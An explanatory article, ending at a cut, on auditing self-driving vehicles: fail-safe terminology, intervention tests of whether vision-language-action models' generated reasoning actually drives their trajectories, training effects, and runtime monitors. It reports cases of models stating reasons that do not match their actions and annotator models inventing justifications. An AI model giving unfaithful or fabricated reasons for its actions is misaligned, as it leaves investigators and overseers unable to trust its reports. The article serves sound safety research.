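# Auditing self-driving vehicles, and making them fail safely when explanations or observations fail

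## How self-driving vehicles explain themselves, and what can fail

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road. The hardware and software that do all the driving are its automated driving system (ADS). Developers design an ADS for specified roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The engineering society SAE grades these systems in its J3016 standard by what they leave to people. A Level 3 system may ask a person in the car to take over, while a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a stop without that help. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 170 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026).

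Because a self-driving vehicle has no driver to ask, people look to the vehicle for the reasons behind its actions. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as information in text, speech or images that gives an intelligible reason, or part of one, for an outcome, but does not require the reason to be true.

### From camera to brake pedal

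When a pedestrian steps into a crosswalk ahead of a modular self-driving car, the car responds in stages, each with its own software. Perception combines camera, radar and lidar (laser range sensor) signals into a list of objects, including the pedestrian. Localization places the car on a map. Planning predicts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, decides to yield, and calculates a path and speed. Control converts those into steering angle and brake pressure. If the car fails to yield, an engineer can inspect the output of each stage to see which one failed to account for the pedestrian. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes this traceability as the advantage of the design, and its weakness as the way early errors pass to later stages and accumulate.

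An end-to-end system replaces the stages with one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving trajectory. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end system that also produces text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one in detail. At the crosswalk, the model receives recent images from several cameras and the car's own recent motion. It converts these inputs into tokens, the numerical units that language models process; one image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A language model then uses the tokens to generate a short text that links a driving decision to its cause, something like "Yield to the pedestrian entering the crosswalk." Such text is called generated reasoning. The decisions in NVIDIA's training examples come from a closed list of fifteen, seven about speed and eight about position across the road. The list has separate entries for yielding to a pedestrian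 and stopping for a red light.

Another network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. It starts from random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, spaced a tenth of a second apart. Simple equations of motion turn these pairs into 64 future positions and headings, which cover 6.4 seconds of driving. In NVIDIA's road tests, the whole cycle took 99 milliseconds.

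The trajectory depends less on the generated text than this sequence suggests. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert in the Alpamayo design draws on everything the language model has stored at each layer, including the images, past motion, prompt and generated text. The car can therefore brake in response to the images, regardless of the generated text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning was only weakly coupled to driving in the four VLAs tested.

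Some vehicles in service fit neither description. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a fast module fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. Both feed a decoder that generates trajectories, and a separate layer on the vehicle checks them. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says the fast module is needed because milliseconds matter when an object appears from behind a parked car. Tsui includes "rationales & text tokens" in his diagram of the Waymo model, but this does not establish that anyone stores that text or shows it to riders.

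NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) still treats fitting large reasoning models into a car as an engineering problem. The company offers its 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for uses that include training other models offline and labeling recorded drives. The text attached to a drive may therefore come from the model that drove or from a larger one that processed the video afterwards. An auditor has to know which, because the larger model had no part in the maneuver.

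### Kinds of explanation and the people who use them

A saliency map is a heat map over a camera image, brightest where the pixels most influenced the output. At a crosswalk, an engineer would hope to see the bright patch on the pedestrian, and would investigate if it were on a billboard.

Counterfactual explanations work by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. In one example that Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce, researchers removed a pedestrian from the scene and the driving command changed from "Stop" to "Go", which identifies the pedestrian as the reason for stopping.

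Generated reasoning is the VLA text described above. A typical sentence, from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), is "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." It reads like a driver's own account, which makes it appealing but may also lead people to believe it too readily.

Developers write fixed status messages in advance, and the software displays them when a condition holds, sometimes with a number filled in. Atakishiyev and colleagues imagine a dashboard showing "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". Their example is based on a real experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign. The driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 and sped up. The imagined message would have matched the car's behavior but given the wrong speed limit. It could still have helped, since a passenger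 who knew the street might have pressed the stop button.

Passengers mostly need short explanations, either a status message or a single sentence. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefit to passengers as trust that matches what the vehicle can do. Omeiza and Kunze's *Explainability* reports a user study in which only people who were told why the car had not done something else commented more positively on trust afterwards. This result is about trust, and a false explanation might also have produced it.

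In remote assistance, people elsewhere use status data and messages to answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path. Omeiza and Kunze describe a car that continuously sends its position error to an operations center. If the error exceeds a set margin, a dashboard there raises an alarm and can prompt safe parking.

Engineers have time, recordings and access to the model, so saliency maps and counterfactuals suit them best. They can also score numerical inputs as a saliency map scores pixels. In a car-following study that Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss, these scores showed that two of the model's five inputs hardly affected its choices. The authors conclude that developers could remove both.

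In the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", which Omeiza and colleagues use as their example, an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing a road alone, with no witnesses. Atakishiyev and colleagues ask, in chronological order, whether the car obeyed the speed limit and detected her before the impact, whether it registered the collision and stopped, and whether it then reported the accident. Investigators arriving afterwards could answer all of these questions from a log that pairs actions with explanations, provided the explanations are true and somebody kept the sensor data to check them against.

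### Three ways to fail

An explanation fails when it is missing, late, ungrounded, unfaithful or inconsistent with the vehicle's action. Whether it is late depends on its purpose. Atakishiyev and colleagues allow milliseconds for a message about a sudden obstacle, seconds for one about a detected stop sign, and days or longer for a post-trip analysis. If an accurate explanation of an emergency stop appears half a minute afterwards, it is too late for the passenger but may still help an investigator.

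An observation failure occurs when the sensor data, or the perception built on it, is too poor, wrong or unfamiliar for the car to drive as normal. Fog, a blind corner and the altered speed sign are examples. An observation failure can occur together with an explanation failure, as with the sign, where a misreading would have led to a false message. It can also occur alone, as when a car at a blind corner displays "View blocked, slowing down", which is a good explanation.

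Instability is harm caused by the reactions themselves when they repeat or spread. A car might slow when low sun dazzles its camera, speed up in a building's shade, and slow again at the next gap between buildings, alarming the driver behind. Many vehicles might also react to the same trigger by stopping at once and blocking a district.

Three words in the definition of explanation failure need more precise definitions. An explanation is grounded if its claims about the scene are true and visible in the sensor data. It is consistent with a trajectory if the trajectory performs the maneuver the explanation states. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. Suppose a car in the right-hand lane is approaching a red light. Its own lane is empty, and a van is waiting in the lane to the left.

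| Generated reasoning | Planned trajectory | Grounded | Consistent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for the red light | Stops at the line | Yes | Yes | Unknown without a test |
| Slow down for the van ahead in our lane | Stops at the line | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Slow down for the red light | Crosses at full speed | Yes | No | No |

The sentence about the van resembles a case from Yu and colleagues, in which a VLA's explanation included a lead vehicle that was actually in the adjacent lane. The sentence is false, but it could still be faithful if the model had placed the van in the wrong lane and braked for that reason. The sentence about the red light in the top row is true but could be unfaithful, because the car might have stopped only because it was already slowing and the model continued the motion. Anyone with the video can judge grounding, and anyone with the trajectory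 can judge consistency, but judging faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

Generated reasoning can be true and consistent but still propose a dangerous maneuver. Yu and colleagues therefore call it reliable only if it is grounded, proposes a safe maneuver and is logically coherent. Their example of an unsafe maneuver is nudging left and overtaking while a car is approaching in the opposing lane.

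### When the action or the explanation is wrong

Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether the vehicle's action is correct and whether the explanation is correct. They illustrate these cases with six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, from a simulator and real roads. They gave each clip, with a question about it, to Video-LLaVA, a video question-answering model. Video-LLaVA was not driving, so its answers describe the driving from outside and could not have caused any maneuver.

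| Action | Explanation | Example | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The car drives properly and the answer describes why | There is none |
| Correct | Incorrect | The car turns right; the answer explains a left turn | The car's visible motion |
| Incorrect | Correct | The car runs a red light; the answer admits that it should have stopped | The explanation itself |
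| Incorrect | Incorrect | The car runs a red light; the answer claims that the light turned green | An independent record of the light |

The clip for the last row showed a car continuing under a red light, and Video-LLaVA actually answered that the light was turning green. The authors wrote the admission in the row above it to show what a good explainer would have said.

A wrong action with a wrong explanation is the hardest to catch because the two errors are consistent with each other. If a car drives through a red light and explains that the light is green, a check that compares the explanation with the trajectory will show no conflict. A passenger looking at a phone gets a reassuring message, and an engineer who searches the logs for "red light" finds nothing to review. To discover the violation, somebody needs a reason to look and evidence about the signal that does not depend on the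 explainer, such as a second detector's output, the signal controller's log or a person's review of the video.

The danger may be greater in a VLA than in this experiment, because the text and the trajectory come from the same images and much of the same computation. One misreading of the light can therefore corrupt both. Six selected clips, half of them paired with deliberately misleading questions, cannot show how often this happens.

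### Safe states and safe stops

Engineers had terms for failing safely long before cars explained themselves in words, but they used those terms loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed how the terms were used and proposed stricter definitions. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f*, they score the system's operability *o(f)* as 1 if it remains in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it remains in a safe state but no longer performs its function, and −1 otherwise.

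A system is fail-safe for *f* when *o(f)* = 0, meaning that it stops performing its function and moves to a defined safe condition. It is fail-operational when *o(f)* = 1 and it performs at least as well as its design requires. For a car, this means that it keeps driving safely after the fault. If *o(f)* = 1 but performance has dropped, the system is fail-degraded. A car that continues in a degraded mode, such as at lower speed or without lane changes, is therefore fail-degraded, though many authors would call it fail-operational.

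Calling a car "fail-safe" means little without a list of the faults it covers. In one steering example, two electric motors turn the wheels, and one fails by ceasing to apply torque and turning freely, which makes that motor fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the design calls for, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to steer safely. The same car may have no safe way to respond if both motors fail.

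Fallback is what the system does when normal driving can no longer be trusted. According to CCAM Taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a glossary entry based on an ISO specification, it is triggered when the vehicle has violated the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) or a failure has impaired its ability to drive. At Level 3, a person may have to perform the fallback. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, citing J3016, notes that a Level 3 system might stop by itself where there is a clear shoulder but need help where there is none.

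The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state at the end of a fallback. It is used, in the J3016 wording quoted by Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued." Its form depends on the place and the fault. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a highway vehicle with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest maneuvers, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

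Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition can exceed the acceptable level of risk, in which case it is not a safe state. A car standing in a fast lane at night is a likely example. Their classes also assume an adequate specification and designers who have fully considered the technology's limits. That assumption doesn't cover a working camera that faces the low sun, or a VLA that outputs a false sentence while every part of it functions as built. The definition of a safe state still covers both cases, so a car may need its fallback even when no component has reported a fault.

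## Testing whether the stated reason drives the action

Testers can't tell from a recording of a drive whether the car stopped because of the text it generated, or produced the text and the stop separately from the same camera images. They therefore change the text or the scene and run the model again.

Researchers had reason to distrust plausible explanations before cars generated any text. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Some popular methods still drew almost the same heat map, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Similar tests for written reasoning came from work on language models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces its method to experiments that cut a model's reasoning short or planted a mistake in it. It also cites a study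 in which misleading cues shifted answers by up to 36 percent although the reasoning never mentioned the cues. Such tests are harder to score for driving because a trajectory can shift by any number of centimeters, and somebody has to decide how large a shift counts as a change, whereas a chatbot's answer to a multiple-choice question either changes or stays the same.

### Editing the text

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea published a test that deals with this by taking two reference measurements, one for harmless rewording and one for driving without visual input. For each recorded scene, they follow these steps:

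1. Run the model and keep its text and its trajectory, *a*.
2. Insert the same text again, unedited, to check the insertion procedure.
3. Change the meaning of the text and decode a new trajectory, *a′*. The camera frames, past motion and random seed stay the same. The seed matters because the Alpamayo action expert starts from random noise.
4. Reword the original text without changing its meaning, and decode another trajectory, *a″*.
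5. Blank the cameras and record how far the trajectory moves when the model cannot see.

The effect of an edit in one scene is then

*Δ = D(a′, a) − D(a″, a)*

where *D* is the distance between two trajectories. The main version of *D* is the average displacement, which takes the gap between matching points and averages it along the whole path. A second version uses only the final point. The subtraction is there because a network reacts a little to any change in its input. Suppose that changing "stop" to "proceed" moves the path by 0.9 meters on average, and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.3 meters. Only the remaining 0.6 meters can be credited to the change of meaning.

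Manalu and colleagues used one language model to write the paraphrases and some of the edits. A model from a different family classified the decision in each text, so that they could confirm that the rewritten and negated texts really called for a different maneuver. They averaged *Δ* over scenes and three random seeds. For Alpamayo-1.5, the newer of the two NVIDIA models in the study, blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 meters on average, and the text edits had these effects:

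| Edit | What happens to the text | Average displacement (*Δ*) | Share of the camera-blanking response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing is left | 0.005 m | 0.2% |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length | 0.098 m | 3.0% |
| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces it | 0.475 m | 14.5% |
| Negate | "Stop to yield" becomes "proceed" | 0.600 m | 18.3% |
| Mistake | "Nudge left" becomes "Nudge right" | 0.639 m | 19.5% |

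The ratio in the last row is 0.639 ÷ 3.28, or about 19.5 percent, so changing the stated decision moved the path about a fifth as far as blinding the model did. The shift grew along the path and reached 2.09 meters at the final point, a little more than the width of a typical car. The effect is small compared with that of losing all vision, but a two-meter shift can determine whether the car passes a parked truck or hits it.

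The row for deleted text shows that Alpamayo-1.5 drove almost exactly the same with no text as with a paraphrase of its own text. The most likely explanation is that the text usually repeats what the model has already extracted from the images, so removing it has little effect, while a contradictory text adds something new and shifts the trajectory. If so, a stated reason can change the driving even when the model didn't need it to drive as it did.

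*D* is a distance, so it doesn't show which way the trajectory changed. A shift of 0.6 meters could be earlier braking, later braking or a swerve, and Manalu and colleagues warn that a larger value does not mean a better or worse trajectory. To test whether the word "stop" makes the car stop, an auditor needs a signed measure, such as the change in distance traveled.

### Agreement without causation

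Besides the two Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, which generates its text and then its driving actions as one sequence of tokens, and ORION, which passes a compressed summary of its reasoning to a separate planner. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public driving dataset with language annotations, and 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. They considered OmniDrive but left it out because its planner does not take the generated reasoning as an input, so the text cannot affect the trajectory and no test is needed.

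They also ran a simpler comparison on the unedited outputs. Whenever a model's text specified a maneuver to the left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. The percentages in the table below are again shares of each model's response to blanked cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Swap | Mistake | Stated and driven direction agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 187 of 202 |
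| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 0.9% | −0.7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 71 of 155 |

Agreement between a model's text and its trajectory does not show that the text determines the trajectory. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated decision in 187 of 202 cases, or 93 percent. But replacing that decision with one from a different scene moved the trajectory by 0.012 meters, while deleting the text moved it by 0.45 meters. AutoVLA needs some text in that position to drive normally, but what the text recommends matters much less.

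AutoVLA's stated reasons and its actions probably agree because they share a cause. The model receives camera images and a driving instruction as well as its own text. An instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a left turn, even if the text has no effect on the turn.

ORION behaves similarly, and two teams found this independently. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran it in the CARLA driving simulator. At low speeds, its planned speed matched its text in 96.5 percent of cases where the text called for acceleration and 85.7 percent where it called for slowing. They then inserted a text that ORION had generated while braking at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.437 meters. Shuffling the words at random shortened it by 0.429 meters, and replacing the whole text with the repeated word "depicts"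 shortened it by 0.846 meters, nearly twice as much as the original text. ORION's text clearly affects its driving, but through learned responses to particular words that have nothing to do with their meaning. A test therefore needs the filler and paraphrase controls, because without them a tester would have seen a braking text cause braking and concluded that the explanation was faithful.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, put the point formally. They divide the model's reasoning into a scene description, a justification and a maneuver, and define a score that multiplies five yes-or-no checks:

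*F = R(image, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, maneuver) × R(maneuver, trajectory) × R(justification, trajectory)*

Each *R* is 1 if the two items fit together and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes *F* zero. Their definition of real faithfulness depends on what happens under intervention. If a tester overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the images must have no other route by which to restore the original path. They prove that a model with this property would pass all five checks under a perfect judge, but note that a model can also pass every check while computing its trajectory by a route that bypasses the text.

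The proof assumes that each step follows correctly from the one before. A model whose explanation places a van in the wrong lane would fail the first check, even if that explanation caused the braking. *F* therefore combines groundedness and consistency, and is best treated as a filter that removes some bad explanations.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

The Alpamayo models did poorly on the direction test. Alpamayo-1.5 ended on its stated side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. Its "left" and "right" trajectories ended a median of only 0.01 meters apart, compared with 7.06 meters for AutoVLA on DriveLM. Whether these results show that the words carry no information depends on what the endpoint measures.

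Driving trajectories normally use the car's starting position and heading as their reference. At 15 meters per second, about 34 mph, a car covers 96 meters in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 meters, the road curves about 9 meters to the side over that distance. If the road curves left and the car nudges one meter right to pass a truck, the car therefore ends about 8 meters to the left of where it was originally pointing. The endpoint test would record a contradiction, even though the car did what its explanation described. If the direction of the nudge is unrelated to the direction of the bend, half of such cases will come out wrong by chance, which is close to what Manalu and colleagues found.

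The models also describe different maneuvers. AutoVLA's 7-meter separation suggests real turns, which are large enough to outweigh most curves in the road. Alpamayo's text often describes small shifts within a lane, and a car that has passed the truck may return to the middle of its lane before the 6.4 seconds end.

Curves may not explain everything. On straight roads, even a small nudge should separate the two groups, unless the cars had already returned to the center. Manalu and colleagues also show individual cases in which Alpamayo-1.5's text does not match its action. Research on robot arms also makes it plausible that direction words really have little effect on the model's actions. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), an earlier experiment that corrupted the reasoning of a manipulation model called DeepThinkVLA found that its actions were sensitive to the objects named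 in the text but not to spatial terms. The figure of 71 in 155 should stay provisional until someone repeats the comparison with offsets measured from the lane's center line, perhaps on DriveAlignBench, the 150 pairs of Alpamayo 1.5 text and trajectory that Yu and colleagues collected in simulation.

This doubt does not apply to the text edits, because the testers compared two trajectories on the same stretch of road. Any curve affects both equally.

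### Changing the scene instead

Testers can also edit the video instead of the text, erasing the object that the text cites. If the text is right about the cause, both the text and the trajectory should change.

Erasing an object properly also means removing its visible effects, such as the red glare of a vehicle's tail lights on the road. Manalu and colleagues identified the key object in each model's text, used software to outline it in every frame and camera view where it appeared, and corrected the outlines by hand. Five people rated three removal programs on realism and on how well they removed shadows and reflections. The best-rated program averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.40 and 3.65. After a final inspection, the team had edited scenes for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Each model then generated a new text and trajectory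 from the edited video.

Once an object was removed, none of the texts still cited it as present or relevant, which is good evidence that these references come from the images. The trajectories did not always change with the texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". Without the truck, the text changed to a nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed roughly the same, so the explanation responded to the scene without describing the driving.

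An object-removal test needs a control equivalent to the paraphrase, because a model might react to any change in the picture. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) masked objects in accident videos, some that had contributed to the accident and some that had not. People changed their driving decision only when a relevant object was masked, while the vision-language models changed theirs at similar rates in both cases. These were small models choosing between stopping, slowing and keeping speed, so the result may not carry over to a full driving VLA. Still, it shows how a tester who hid only the relevant objects could mistake a reaction to any masking for understanding.

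Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to insert fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists into 66 German driving scenes. Gemini, a language model from the image generator's maker, then judged whether each driving model's text and trajectory responded properly, and whether the trajectory's response matched the reason in the text. Alpamayo-1.5's text responded in 16.9 percent of cases and its trajectory in 15.4 percent, but the two responded together in only 4.6 percent. With an inserted cyclist ahead, its text said it would yield, but its trajectory steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on artificial images, and the researchers treat the scores as directional evidence, not as a measure of driving ability.

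### The dispute over Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 is "strongly causal". Four months later, Manalu and colleagues described the link between reasoning and driving as weak. Both teams edited the same model's text, and their measurements disagree less than their conclusions.

Nguyen and colleagues put the model on an empty simulated street with a green light and inserted a text about a pedestrian or a stopped car. The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 meters for the pedestrian and 0.39 meters for the car. A text telling it to accelerate raised the distance by 0.08 meters. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing in any of 24 control experiments. Unlike the KAIST distances, this measure has a sign, so it shows that texts about braking shorten the trajectory and texts about accelerating lengthen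 it.

These shifts are modest, like those at KAIST. Nguyen and colleagues call theirs strong because the braking texts moved the trajectory by about one standard deviation of the ordinary variation between runs. Manalu and colleagues compared theirs with the effect of removing vision, which is so large that almost any other effect looks weak beside it.

Much of the remaining difference comes from repetition. The KAIST team changed the text once per scene and measured one planned trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues also let the car drive, inserting the false text at every step, so the small reductions in speed accumulated. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the imaginary obstacle had traveled 20.1 meters less than the unedited one, about a third of the route. On a quiet suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 repeatedly described speed bumps and animals that weren't there and failed to finish in all four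 attempts. When given text telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. A reasoning error that persists for several seconds can therefore affect driving far more than one would expect from a single edited trajectory.

The effect of a false text also depends on what the cameras show. On an empty road, little in the images contradicts the text, whereas the KAIST scenes came from real traffic. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by placing obstacles in the simulated road and continuously telling the model that the way was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Without the false text, the model stopped for the obstacle every time. The simulated images were also unlike the real video on which NVIDIA had trained the model, which probably weakened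 its vision and made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds, but they expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 rationales that called for incompatible maneuvers. The model's trajectory did not change with the rationale, whichever inputs they masked. This appears to contradict both teams' findings, but it comes from a single scene, which the paper presents as proof that such a case exists. The stopped car in the Uber experiment shows how text can have no effect in one scene even when the model responds to it in others. Strong visual evidence could have determined the path here, or the car's recent motion could have determined it when the images were hidden.

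Their main experiment instead tests whether models that drive well also understand causes. They wrote 7,285 questions about causes in real driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also built 1,000 reference trajectories for such altered scenes. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error in the original scenes (*r* = −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 planned fairly accurate trajectories but answered only 37 percent of the questions correctly, below the 46 percent expected from guessing. Its low score may be partly due to format, because the testers counted any answer they could not parse as wrong. Good driving is therefore poor evidence that a model understands causes, but a correlation across models does not show whether a given model's text influences its own trajectory.

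*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) studies the older Alpamayo-R1 and uses "faithful" more loosely. Across 300 outputs from 100 scenarios, the text matched the scene 42.5 percent of the time, which measures grounding, and the reasoning was consistent with the action 48.3 percent of the time on average. The paper also reports 94 missed pedestrians. These would be serious defects in an explanation given to an investigator, but neither percentage shows whether the text influenced the car's action, because a false text can drive the action and, as AutoVLA has shown, a matching text may have nothing to do with it.

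The experiments support the conclusion that Alpamayo 1.5's text can change its driving, with the most influence when the images are ambiguous or the false text persists. In ordinary scenes, the model seems to drive much the same without the text. These results are averages, so they cannot establish what happened in a particular crash. To find out, an investigator would need the recorded inputs, the model and the random seed, and would have to edit the text from that drive and decode the trajectory again.

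Stronger coupling also makes the car more vulnerable to errors in the text, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text controls the car, a hallucinated clear road can make it hit someone. Removing that control protects the car from such errors but makes its explanations worthless as evidence about its decisions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest either catching hallucinations before they affect the trajectory or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions.

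### What training does to the link

The weakness begins in training. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Alpamayo's language model learns to reproduce a reference text, while its action expert learns to turn noise into a recorded trajectory. Each has its own error measure, and neither penalizes a trajectory that doesn't depend on the text. If the images are enough to predict the path, the action expert can do well without learning to use the text.

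The reference texts may be flawed too. Developers often have a large model write them after showing it the recorded future trajectory, so it knows what the driver did and only has to supply a reason. A VLA trained on such texts learns to rationalize. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, asked people to rate texts written with and without access to the trajectory. The raters found severe hallucinations in 50 percent of the texts written with access and 29 percent of those written without it. In one example, the annotating model invented a mandatory-turn sign to justify a turn.

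*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the reference text from a conventional rule-based planner. The planner outputs a trajectory and a record of its active constraints, its safety checks and the options it considered, and software converts this record into sentences. The sentences therefore describe what determined the planner's trajectory. A VLA trained on them could still learn to produce text that has no influence on its own trajectory, so the intervention tests remain necessary.

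After this stage, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs and training favors those that receive high rewards. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a multi-stage process with dedicated training for reasoning and for aligning outputs. Establishing whether reinforcement learning makes explanations more faithful is harder than it looks.

The evidence in favor comes from comparing the two Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1, as released, had no reinforcement learning and Alpamayo-1.5 did. Swapping the text had 2.2 percent as much effect as blanking the cameras in R1 and 14.5 percent as much in 1.5. For negating the text, the figures were 3.1 and 18.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found effects three to five times weaker in R1. Both teams link the difference to reinforcement learning. But Manalu and colleagues write that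 the models differ only in this final training, while Nguyen and colleagues write that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, any of the three changes could have strengthened the text's effect.

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and an annotator judged the texts. The trajectories often improved when the text stayed the same or got worse. They then ran a better-controlled experiment on their own planner. They trained several versions from the same checkpoint, changing only the reward, and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, which was absent from the training data. The last column gives the share of outputs that passed all five consistency checks.

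| What the training rewarded | Average trajectory error | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectory only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Trajectory, plus response to swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Trajectory, plus similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Trajectory, plus a learned consistency critic | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding only accurate trajectories cut the trajectory error by a third and also improved consistency. Adding a critic named Pinocchio, which scores the five checks, raised consistency by another 18 percentage points and increased the trajectory error by less than 4 percent. The gain may be partly an artifact of the judging, because Gemini labeled the data that trained Pinocchio and then graded the results. The consistency score may also miss improvements in faithfulness, since it barely changed in the third row,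 where training directly rewarded a response to interventions, the property closest to faithfulness.

The version trained with Pinocchio responded properly to the inserted hazards in both text and trajectory in 7.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported improvement is 1.6-fold. If each scene had one output, the rates would correspond to five successes against three, too few to rank the models.

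Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two vision-language models to choose among possible trajectories. Rewarding only the correct choice raised the larger model's accuracy from 56.6 to 76.4 percent, but its score for the quality of its causal reasoning rose only from 0.431 to 0.442. Adding a reward for evidence cited in the text raised that score to 0.658 and accuracy slightly, to 77.9 percent. The pattern did not hold for the smaller model, which improved on both measures with the correct-choice reward alone.

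A reward can also damage abilities that nobody is measuring. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were derived from. On causal questions, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 34 percentage points lower than its parent model, while another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2 points lower than its own. Chembu and colleagues attribute this difference to reward design, because the largest losses occurred in models whose rewards tied reasoning to familiar trajectories. But the finished models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment by Foutter and colleagues.

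Text can change a model's behavior without improving its understanding of causes. Oh and Lee trained models to write out what would have prevented an accident before choosing an action, and the models became more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B identified 45.7 percent of the situations that called for a stop, up from 21.7 percent, but its accuracy in situations where it should have kept its speed fell from 59.3 to 45.1 percent. The shift persisted after reinforcement learning. The model's attention to the images did not change meaningfully, and Oh and Lee conclude that the exercise taught a habit of caution.

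Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The Alpamayo measurements above come from 10-billion-parameter models, and the response to swapped text rose nearly sevenfold between two of them with the same architecture. NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 2 Super therefore needs its own intervention tests, and any deployed model needs new ones after an update to its training data, reward or language model.

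## Checking explanations while the vehicle drives

Intervention tests are too slow for a car that replans ten times a second, so it needs a simpler check on the road. Yu and colleagues designed a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during the drive and raises an alarm when the driving breaks a set condition. Their condition is that the trajectory should match the model's own text, so if the text calls for a left lane change, the trajectory should contain one. The monitor checks only this consistency, so faithfulness still has to be tested in the laboratory.

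### Deciding whether the text is usable

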